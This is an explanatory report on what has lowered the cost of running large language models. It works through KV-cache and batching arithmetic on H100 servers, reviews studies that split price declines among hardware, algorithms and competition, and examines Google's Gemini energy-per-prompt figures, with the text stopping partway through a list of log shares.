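# What has made large language models cheaper to run: hardware-aware engineering or model design

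## How the cost of a token arises and which levers lower it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text, such as a question or a page of computer code, and computes which short piece of text is likely to come next. It appends that piece and repeats the process. Developers train the model once, at great expense, and then run it each time a user sends a request, which is called inference. Inference occupies expensive chips for every word the model writes, so unlike training, it costs money with each request. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) argues that this cost determines whether the technology is economically viable.

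In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the inference cost of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% every quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year.

Part of the fall in cost came from newer chips, which do more work per dollar. The rest came from hardware-aware engineering and model design, and is harder to apportion between them. Hardware-aware engineering changes code, scheduling and memory use so that a model runs better on given chips, without changing the model itself. Model design in the narrow sense means the architecture, which is the arrangement of a model's computations. In the broad sense it also includes training a small model to match a large one and then running the small one instead. How much any of these can save depends on what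 a server does while it generates text.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Language models process text in tokens, units of about four characters of English. Each token requires a long series of multiplications with the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of weights. These are stored in the memory of the chips that run the model, usually GPUs (graphics processing units, which perform many calculations in parallel), and a chip must fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply by them.

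A request passes through two phases. In prefill, the server processes the whole prompt at once because all its tokens are already available, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. In decode, the server writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as similar to training and often limited by how fast the chip computes, and decode as limited by memory. The phases are separate enough that many operators run them on different servers.

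The KV cache links them. In each layer of the model, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. For this, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to a later one, and the value to pass information to that later token. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the server stores them in the KV cache. Gschwind explains in *AI*, an article for *ACM Queue*, that without the cache the server would have to recompute the entire context for every token it adds. With the cache, it computes only the newest token but must reread the stored keys and values of all the others each time. The cache also takes up memory in proportion to the combined length of the prompt and answer.

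Decoding for one user at a time uses a chip inefficiently, because the server has to fetch every weight of the model, perhaps a hundred gigabytes or more, to produce a token of about four characters. Batching reduces this waste by advancing many requests in the same step, so that fetching the weights once produces a token for each request. The number of requests processed together is the batch size. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX, Pope compares batching to a railway timetable. A train leaves about every 20 milliseconds with whichever requests are ready, whether or not it is full. He estimates that serving users one at a time can raise the cost per token by up to a factor of a thousand.

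Batching has a limit, though, because requests share the weights but not the cache, since each user has a different conversation. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha about the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, divides the time of a decode step into a fixed part for reading the weights, which the whole batch shares, and a variable part for reading the caches.

### The cost formula and the roofline

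The cost of a token follows from a division:

cost per token = price of the server per hour ÷ tokens the server produces per hour

The price of the server is easy to look up, at least for rented machines. The number of tokens depends on how long each step takes, and for that engineers use a rule of thumb, the roofline model. A chip can do two things at once, fetch numbers from memory and calculate with numbers it already has. So a step takes as long as the slower of the two:

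step time = the larger of (bytes to read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations to perform ÷ operations per second)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from its memory each second. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) builds a theory of serving costs on this rule, and most of the arithmetic below follows that paper.

Consider Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for this work. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it has time for roughly 300 operations on every byte it fetches. Decode for a single user needs far fewer. Each parameter takes up two bytes and takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which makes one operation per byte. The arithmetic units are busy for about a three-hundredth of the time. A second request doubles the useful work and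 adds almost nothing to the step, if its cache is small. Erdil calls the batch size at which the two times become equal the critical batch size:

critical batch size = (bytes per parameter × operations per second) ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For the H100 and 16-bit numbers, the formula gives a batch size of about 300 requests. Until the batch reaches that size, each added request lowers the cost of every token without slowing generation. Beyond it, generation slows and the cost per token stops falling. The formula ignores the KV cache, which greatly changes the result for long conversations.

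### A worked example

The example here is a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. It has 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, and 80 layers. Attention in each layer runs in 64 parallel parts, called heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. The model runs on a server of eight H100 chips, each with 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Each chip rents for $2 an hour. Every request has 8,192 tokens of context, about 33,000 characters of English.

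Together the chips hold 640 GB, read 26.8 TB a second and cost $16 an hour. The weights take up 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB. For each token of context, the KV cache takes up

2 × 80 layers × 64 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 2.62 MB

where the first 2 stands for key and value and the last for the two bytes of a 16-bit number. For 8,192 tokens that comes to 21.5 GB. A text that would fit in 33 kilobytes on a disk therefore takes up more than a quarter of a chip's memory while the model is answering it.

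After the weights have gone in, 500 GB remain for caches, and 500 ÷ 21.5 leaves room for 23 requests. The costs of serving one request at a time, and of serving all 23 together, work out like this:

| | One request | 23 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weights read per step | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| KV caches read per step | 21.5 GB | 493.9 GB |
| Total read per step | 161.5 GB | 633.9 GB |
| Time per step at 26.8 TB/s | 6.03 ms | 23.65 ms |
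| Tokens per second, all users together | 166 | 972 |
| Tokens per hour | 0.60 million | 3.50 million |
| Cost per million output tokens at $16 an hour | about $27 | about $4.60 |

The roofline rule also includes arithmetic time. For 23 requests, the multiplications with weights and caches require about 3.7 × 10¹² operations, which eight H100s could finish in half a millisecond. Reading takes nearly fifty times as long, so it limits the speed in both columns.

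The cost per million tokens has two parts. Reading the weights costs $23.22 divided by the batch size, and reading the cache costs $3.56 whatever the batch size. The total is $26.78 for one request and $1.01 + $3.56 = $4.57 for a batch of 23. Because batching doesn't reduce the cache cost, a token would still cost more than three quarters of what it costs with 23 requests even if the chips had unlimited memory and the server could take thousands at once. Erdil finds more generally that, for models with conventional attention, memory bandwidth limits long-context decoding at every batch size. Where every head keeps its own keys and values, the chips cannot reach even 1% of their arithmetic capacity once attention dominates. The cache cost is why batching makes tokens only about six times cheaper here, compared with Pope's factor of a thousand. His figure applies where the weights dominate,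 above all in very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each token.

The cheaper service is also slower. A lone user receives 166 tokens a second, while each of the 23 users receives 42. The Dwarkesh Podcast lecture starts from companies' "fast modes", which deliver tokens 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price. Pope attributes this trade-off mainly to batch size.

Real servers differ from the example in several ways, most of which raise the cost. No chip sustains its nominal bandwidth. Erdil assumes 75% of it, which would raise the two results to about $36 and $6.10. The eight chips must also exchange partial results in every layer, which takes time even when there is little data to send. Erdil's fuller calculation includes these exchanges. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on eight H100s, with short contexts and 127 requests in the batch, he gets 69 tokens per second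 for each user, or about 14 milliseconds per step. Reading the weights alone at nominal bandwidth would take 5 milliseconds. The cost of a token also depends strongly on context length. Erdil's set-up costs $0.52 per million tokens, far below the example's $4.60, because short contexts leave almost no cache to read.

The example omits prefill, the processing of input tokens. Erdil estimates that prefill on a 70-billion-parameter model costs about $0.11 per million tokens with the chips fully used, and expects real servers to reach at least half that efficiency. At $0.11, a prompt of 8,192 tokens costs about a tenth of a cent, as much as generating 200 tokens in the full batch. That is negligible for an answer of several pages, but it is most of the cost of a one-line answer to a long document.

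Idle time also raises the cost per token, because rent is due whether or not the server is in use. A server that is idle half the day doubles the cost of every token, and one that runs with half-full batches nearly doubles the part of the cost that the batch shares. The example also assumes that all the memory is available for weights and caches, although software needs some of it as working space, and that the context stays at 8,192 tokens, although it grows with every token of the answer.

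The rent of $2 an hour is a round figure that both Erdil and Pope use, and it is now low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for actual rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers. At $2.74, the full batch would cost about $6.30 per million tokens. The ratio between the two columns stays the same, because rent multiplies both.

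### The levers

With the cost broken down this way, one can say where each way of saving money takes hold.

| Lever | What changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip improvement | The hardware | More bandwidth, memory or arithmetic per dollar of rent |
| Hardware-aware engineering | Code, scheduling, use of memory | Fuller batches, less idle time, bandwidth closer to its nominal value |
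| Quantization | The number of bits per stored number | Fewer bytes of weights, of cache, or of both |
| Architecture | The structure of the model | A smaller cache, or fewer parameters at work for each token |
| Smaller model trained to match a larger one | The whole model | Fewer weights and usually a smaller cache |

A better chip helps only to the extent that it improves whatever limits the work. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. In the worked example, a buyer of the later chip would benefit from the added bandwidth but hardly at all from the added arithmetic speed. That comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic, which language models do not need, and Pope judges that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth has stayed about the same in more recent chips, from Nvidia's A100 to its B100. Even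 so, a new chip's headline computing power is not enough to predict the cost of decode.

Engineering includes filling a place in the batch as soon as a request finishes and packing caches into memory without gaps. How much it can save depends on how inefficient the serving was before. In the example, going from one request to 23 cuts the cost by a factor of 5.9, but no scheduler can achieve a second reduction of that size, because each request still incurs $3.56 for its own cache. Speculative decoding can lower even this cost. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so one reading of weights and cache can yield more than one token. A serving team would naturally count this as engineering, and fairly so, since the method reproduces the large model's output probabilities exactly.

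Quantization stores a model's numbers and computes with them in fewer bits. It is a separate category because it involves both hardware and model design. The chip must support the shorter format, and the model's numbers change slightly. Gschwind notes that simple quantization of a finished model can reduce accuracy somewhat, especially when it is aggressive.

The best-known architectural change is the mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into many blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. This reduces arithmetic, but all the blocks must stay in memory, and Ma and Patterson say the extra memory and communication make inference harder. Other changes shrink the KV cache, for example by having several attention heads share keys and values.

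Better training methods and data can allow a smaller model to replace a larger one. Distillation can do the same: developers train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher".

Published estimates often divide the causes of falling costs differently. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) separates competition, hardware and "algorithmic progress", which it defines as all technical progress outside hardware. This category includes better training data, distillation and mixture of experts, and by the same definition it also includes better serving software. A large figure for algorithmic progress could therefore come mostly from engineering or mostly from model design.

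### Dividing the credit

Savings from hardware and software multiply, so if a new chip halves the cost of a token and better software then cuts what remains to a fifth, the token costs a tenth of what it did. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks (2020)* observes that hardware and algorithmic gains also multiply in training, and that neither is negligible over longer periods. Gundlach and colleagues rely on this observation when they divide the fall in prices by the part due to hardware and treat the remainder as algorithmic.

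When two improvements multiply together, dollars are a poor way to divide the credit, because each one's share depends on which is counted first. Suppose a token costs $10, the chip halves the cost, and the software cuts it to a fifth. If the chip is counted first, the cost falls from $10 to $5 and then to $1, so the chip saves $5 and the software $4. If the software is counted first, the cost falls from $10 to $2 and then to $1, so the chip saves only $1.

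Logarithms remove this difficulty because they turn multiplication into addition. A lever's log share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total reduction. The chip's share is log 2 ÷ log 10, or 30%, and the software's is log 5 ÷ log 10, or 70%, whichever is counted first.

Log shares assume that each change lowers the cost by the same factor whatever else has changed, which is not always true of inference. Suppose a redesign halves the example's KV cache. For a server that handles one request at a time, the cost falls from $26.78 to $25.00, a factor of 1.07. For a full server it falls from $4.57 to $2.29, a factor of 2, because the cache makes up most of the data read and because 46 requests now fit where 23 did before. Batching and the redesign together reduce the cost by a factor of 11.7 in either order, but the redesign's log share is 28% if batching came first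 and 3% if the redesign did. Each share is correct only for its own sequence of changes, so when the sequence is unknown, the shares are approximate at best.

### The same model or the same ability

"Cheaper than last year" can mean two things. A fixed-model comparison compares the cost of running one model at two dates or on two systems. A fixed-capability comparison tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance, such as a benchmark score, with any model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) uses fixed-capability comparisons on five benchmarks, which give the factor of 13 a year.

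The choice of comparison partly determines the answer. A fixed-model comparison holds the architecture and the number of parameters constant, so it excludes any savings from model design, however large they have been elsewhere. All the measured savings come from chips and engineering, plus quantization if one accepts that a model in fewer bits is still the same model. A fixed-capability comparison includes savings from every lever.

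It also captures how many tokens an answer takes, which cost per token cannot show. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. To solve about 27% of it, OpenAI's o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The total cost fell only about threefold, which means that each token had become roughly three times as expensive.

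The weak point of fixed-capability comparisons is the benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use and seem more brittle, so a small model may not fully replace a large one with the same score. Some of the measured fall in cost could therefore reflect a fall in quality that the benchmarks do not detect.

Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for text and code models and used them to make both kinds of comparison in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of the same models fell by about 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms). At constant quality, which Zhu estimates from benchmark scores, it fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, with a wide margin of error from 0.11 to 0.89). The whole difference came from new models, which entered the market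 at prices close to those of the models they surpassed.

Zhu's data are list prices, so they don't show that engineering and better chips made existing models only 7% cheaper to run. A provider whose costs fall can keep its list price and take the difference as profit, or grant unpublished discounts. Prices can also change abruptly. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens in the summer of 2026. The cost of running Luna may have fallen earlier, or by less.

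Prices for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, reflect costs more closely. Gundlach and colleagues argue that providers of these models cannot charge much more than the chips cost, because any competitor can offer the same model. Evidence Erdil gathered in 2024 is consistent with this, as providers of Llama 3 appeared to charge less than twice what the GPUs cost to rent.

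## What market prices show about the sources of cheaper inference

Prices are the most plentiful evidence on the cost of inference. Providers post them online, the Internet Archive keeps old copies, and anyone who knows how many tokens a model needs for a test can work out what the test would have cost on a given date. But a price also includes the seller's profit or loss. Roodman's study for Epoch AI measures how fast the price of a given ability has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, try to estimate how much each cause contributed to a similar fall.

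### How fast the price of a given ability fell

Roodman found an average fall of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks, but the rate varied between them. Roodman and Bye give 39–43% a quarter for the game puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) and 50–52% for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year). The fall was also uneven over time. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026.

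How fast the price of a performance level falls depends more on how long ago a model first reached that level than on which benchmark measures it. Just after a model first reaches a level, the price falls by 66% a quarter, equivalent to a 75-fold drop per year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If they are right, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from better engineering or models.

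Their example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3, which they say came out on 31 January 2025, could score 75% for an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The starting model was probably the smaller o3-mini, because OpenAI released it on that date and the full o3 only in April. Zhu's price records also first include o3-mini in February 2025, and a score of about 75% fits it too. Either way, the example is not typical, because a 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year, close to the pace Roodman finds for newly reached levels and six times his average.

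Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, takes the study to mean that frontier models are "rapidly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance". That goes beyond the data, which record what buyers would have paid rather than the cost of running the models.

Other estimates of how fast prices have fallen differ widely. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski et al., 2025) examines prices per token for six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year, and across all the milestones the factor ranged from 9 to 900. Epoch AI added that the fastest declines had come within the previous year and might not persist.

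Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fall by a factor of only 5 to 10 a year, and they give three reasons why their estimate is lower. They measure the price of a whole benchmark run, which doesn't fall if a model has cheaper tokens but needs many more of them. Their data begin in April 2024 and miss the first year of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Their data also include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

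Zhu's estimated price decline of 40% a year is slower still. Part of the difference arises because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. But even the lowest price per token in Zhu's data fell by only 37% a year among models above the median ability of January 2025, and by 57% among those above the 75th percentile. Much of the remaining difference may come from the number of tokens per answer, which Zhu's main index leaves out. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it fell. However, the token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test Roodman's result.

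### Taking margins and chips out of the price

Gundlach and colleagues collected each model's lowest posted input and output prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models and providers. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's runs of three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software. They added a data point whenever a model's price changed, so GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified has 21 from 19.

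To these data they fitted the equation

log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit is the logarithm of score / (1 − score). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and using it assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as a model uses more computation. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a constant score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of 5.3 a year, since e^1.67 is about 5.3.

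Gundlach and colleagues base their main results only on models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no earlier model beat on both score and price. A buyer who cares about cost would be unlikely to choose any other. With this restriction, the factor by which prices fall each year rises from 3.8 to 5.3 on GPQA Diamond and from 7.0 to 11.7 on AIME. The researchers attribute the difference to the many models that developers build for other purposes, such as speed.

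The restriction also produces some decline by itself. A model from early 2024 has few predecessors that could beat it, while one from late 2025 has dozens, so expensive late models drop out of the sample more often than expensive early ones. The fall along the frontier is real for a buyer, who can choose the cheapest good model, but it is a less reliable measure of technical progress. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, prices fall by a factor of 4.6 a year with the restriction and 1.2 without it. The second figure is smaller than the decline that better chips alone should have produced.

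To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues next estimate the trend for open-weight models alone, whose prices should stay close to computing costs. They interpret the difference between this trend and the general one as the effect of competition on margins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* finds that a model's size predicts its price fairly well on the host Deep Infra, which offers some support for the assumption that open-weight prices stay close to costs.

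Distinguishing lower profit margins from better technology also matters for forecasting prices. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while innovation could continue for longer.

The comparison assumes that open and closed models improve technically at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because open models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year. Their general sample also includes the open models, so the ratio of the two trends understates the difference between closed and open models.

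Last, they divide the open-weight trend by 1.43, the factor they use for the yearly gain in hardware. The table gives the annual factors by which prices fell for models on the frontier, with 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open-weight models, after hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |

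The last row gives the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, about a factor of 3 per year. SWE-bench Verified adds little evidence because its general factor of 4.7 is so uncertain and it has too few open models for a separate trend. The interval runs from 0.7 to 32, and since it includes factors below 1, prices on that benchmark may have risen.

On GPQA Diamond, the total factor of 5.3 is the product of 3.2 for algorithms, 1.43 for hardware and 1.15 for competition. On a log scale, the algorithmic share is log 3.2 ÷ log 5.3, or 70%.

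| Share of the fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 70% | 48% |
| Hardware | 21% | 15% |
| Competition | 9% | 37% |

The algorithmic factor is almost the same on both benchmarks, but competition accounts for a factor of 1.15 a year on one and 2.5 on the other. Since the hardware factor is the same in both columns, the whole difference in the shares comes from competition.

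The intervals are too wide for much confidence in either column. If the total fall on GPQA Diamond was a factor of 5.3, the algorithmic factor would account for 26% of it at the bottom of its interval and more than all of it at the top. The trends for all models and for open models are also too close on this benchmark to establish any effect of competition. Gundlach and colleagues cite *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) as support for their figure of 3 times a year, but its factor of 3.1 covers the whole period from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8 times a year.

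### The hardware figure

The factor of 1.43 seems to rest on a misreading. Gundlach and colleagues write that the cost of a fixed amount of computing fell by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. But their source, Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), reports 30% more performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3, which lowers the cost of the same work by only 23%. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.6 on AIME, and its share to 76% and 52%. These changes are small compared with the confidence intervals.

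It matters more whether the long-run average fits these nineteen months. Epoch AI has since calculated the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and found that it grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most of the spending. If hardware had halved the cost of inference each year throughout the period of the price data, it would account for 41% of the price fall on GPQA Diamond, and the algorithmic factor would shrink from 3.2 to 2.3. That probably overstates hardware's contribution, because providers kept running their older chips alongside the new ones.

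Epoch AI's figure also describes peak arithmetic speed, while the cost of decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, so a chip that runs twice as fast only because its numbers are half as long shows no gain. If Gundlach and colleagues had used this measure, they would have counted any savings from shorter number formats as algorithmic.

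### What the algorithmic remainder contains

The algorithmic remainder combines the effects of serving software, quantization, architecture and training, so a factor of 3.2 a year could be a doubling from serving software and a factor of 1.6 from better models, or the reverse. The calculation gives good reason to think that chips were not the main cause, but it cannot show whether engineering or model design contributed more.

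The remainder also includes savings that involve no technical progress. When traffic grows, a host can run fuller batches without changing its software or models, which lowers the cost per token. Gundlach and colleagues have no data on how full the servers were.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) applies a similar method to a longer period, 2020 to 2026, when token prices fell about 600-fold. It attributes 103.7% of the reduction to the productivity residual, the part that measured inputs do not explain, and −0.9% to GPU hardware. It concludes that innovation in software and architecture drove the decline. A negative contribution from hardware is hard to believe, since several generations of faster chips came into use during those years. The paper also reports that price cuts shifted from technology-driven to competition-driven in May 2024. If competition cut prices by squeezing margins,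 the residual includes those cuts too and overstates innovation.

The timing of price falls is weak evidence about what makes up the remainder. In Zhu's index, February and September 2025 account for half of the fall between January 2025 and July 2026. New models arrived in both months, with DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 43% of the September change, and prices of models already on sale hardly contributed. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found only one proprietary model whose token price changed. Several of the new models were small, which would fit an explanation based on model design in the broad sense. But a company that has improved its serving software may wait until its next model to pass on the saving, and the price fall would then appear to come from the new model rather than from engineering. Hosts of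 open models do sometimes cut prices on unchanged models, and those cuts cannot be mistaken for the effect of a new model.

The causes of falling prices also seem to differ with model ability. When Gundlach and colleagues group models by GPQA Diamond score, prices fall by a factor of 31 a year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest. Even with the lower hardware factor of 1.3, chips would account for about half of the fall in the lowest group and less than a tenth in the highest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that more distillation or wider use of mixture-of-experts models may explain the fall in the highest group. They also find a sudden price drop among closed models scoring between 40% and 60%, but not among open ones, and suspect that competition caused it.

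Gundlach and colleagues isolate one architectural change by drawing separate price-performance frontiers for open dense models and open mixture-of-experts models. Dense models are cheapest at the lowest accuracy. At moderate and high cost, mixture-of-experts models make up much of the frontier, and their advantage grows as error rates fall. Dense models stop improving at an error rate of about 40%. The researchers offer two possible explanations for why dense models are cheapest at low accuracy. Each expert may need a minimum size to be useful, which a small model cannot provide, and choosing experts and moving data between them adds overhead that matters more at small scale.

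They warn against attributing the gap between the frontiers to architecture, because the mixture-of-experts models in their sample are often newer and may also have better data, training methods or other improvements. A fair test would need two models that differ only in architecture, and a price list does not provide such pairs.

### Prices below cost

Companies may be selling inference at a loss. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) asserts that providers with spare capacity sell it below marginal cost to win market share, and compares this to the early years of liberalised electricity markets. Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, argues that investors' money allows AI companies to run large losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. He expects that adding the losses back would make the price curve much flatter.

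A subsidy makes progress look faster than it is only if the subsidy grows. If every provider always charged half its costs, prices would still fall as fast as costs. But suppose the hosts of open models charged their full costs in April 2024 and only half their costs in November 2025. The growing subsidy alone would have cut prices by a factor of 1.55 a year over those nineteen months, and removing its effect would lower the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to about 2.1.

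This objection is weaker for open-weight data. Competition among hosts keeps margins low, but it does not stop a host from selling at a loss. A company that only hosts other people's models has less to gain from doing so than a laboratory that wants to win users for its own, but it may have investors willing to pay for growth. Gundlach and colleagues excluded free offers, which they took to be promotions, so their data omit the most obvious subsidies. But they used the lowest price for each model, and a host that discounts heavily is likely to set that price.

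The best check is to compare prices directly with computing costs, as Erdil did for Llama 3 in 2024. Companies hosting the model appeared to charge somewhat more than the GPUs cost to rent, so they were not subsidising their customers at the start of the period. If that margin disappeared by late 2025, competition would account for part of the fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic.

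Outsiders cannot check closed models this way, because they don't know the size of the model or the hardware it runs on. Subsidies are therefore more likely to distort Roodman and Zhu's totals, which include closed models, than the open-weight trend.

### Why the best models cost more to use

While the price of a given score fell, the cost of running the best available model on the three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both can be true because the best model changes. In their example, the price falls tenfold while a further 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new best result costs ten times as much as the old one.

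Much of the extra inference comes from reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1 produced more than 44 million tokens on seven benchmarks, while GPT-4o, which does not reason this way, produced about 5.5 million. Testing o1 cost $2,767. In an extreme case from Gundlach and colleagues' paper, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. The best models have also grown larger, which makes each token more expensive to produce.

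Gundlach and colleagues compared the rise in scores with and without an adjustment for the cost of running the benchmark, to see how much of the progress depended on higher spending. The adjustment roughly halves the rate of improvement among models on the frontier on GPQA Diamond, but makes much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct solutions, improved performance in mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match one from about three months earlier that cost $1.00.

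The price per token has become a poor guide to what a task costs because answers now vary so much in length. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models in pairs on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times as much.

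## Google's Gemini: energy per prompt, May 2024 to May 2025

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's measurements of the electricity its Gemini assistant uses to answer text prompts. These measurements come from a working service, so they are more direct evidence than posted prices. Electricity use for the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. The paper attributes a factor of 23 to "model improvements" and a factor of 1.4 to better use of machines. The larger factor does not establish that model design mattered more, because the paper does not define "model improvements" and because the median can change simply when people use different models.

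### What Google measured

The researchers listed every language model that serves the Gemini app, including supporting models that classify prompts or route them to other models. They identified the machines that ran each model and measured the power those machines drew. To calculate the energy used, including while idle, they multiplied the power by the hours each machine was assigned to a model. They then added the data centre's own consumption, mainly for cooling and power conversion, and divided the total by the number of prompts.

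For the median text prompt in May 2025, this came to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh):

| Component | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and their memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The count leaves out training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's control.

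Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh per prompt, which is closer to what laboratory benchmarks measure. It covers only the energy used by active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Across the whole fleet, active AI chips use 0.14 Wh. Some of the difference probably reflects how fully the machines are used, although the most efficient data centres may also have newer chips or run a different mix of models.

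### How Google builds the median

The 0.24 Wh figure is one model's average energy per prompt, not the median of individually measured prompts. For each day, Google calculates each model's average energy per prompt and ranks the models from lowest to highest. It then counts prompts up the ranking until it reaches half of the day's total, and uses the average for the model that served the prompt at that point. It calculates the monthly figure the same way.

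This makes the result very sensitive to the mix of models. Suppose an app has a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 4 Wh. If the small model handles 49% of prompts, the halfway point falls on the large model and the median is 4 Wh. If the small model's share rises to 51%, the median drops 20-fold to 0.2 Wh. The total electricity for the same number of prompts falls by less than 4%, and neither model has become more efficient. With more models, the jumps would usually be smaller, but the median would still move in steps.

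Google's recent changes to the app show how such a shift can happen. From 9 October 2026, people without a subscription can use only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the app's three models, according to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they lost access to Flash and Pro and that Google gave no reason. If these users send more than half of all text prompts, the median energy per prompt is now that of a Flash-Lite prompt, regardless of whether any model has become more efficient.

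Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a great deal of energy. Some of these involve many tokens, and others go to models whose machines are underused. These outliers also vary over time, which would make an average unstable. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user's prompt but poor for studying costs, since the bill depends on the average and the high-energy prompts may make up much of it.

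Vahdat and Dean, who co-wrote the paper, acknowledge in a footnote to *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (2025) that the median may change as Google adds models and as people use chatbots differently. They add that no independent party has verified the data.

### Dividing the 33-fold fall

The two published factors multiply to 23 × 1.4 = 32.2, which agrees with 33 after rounding. Their log shares are:

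- model improvements: log 23 ÷ log 32.2 = 90%
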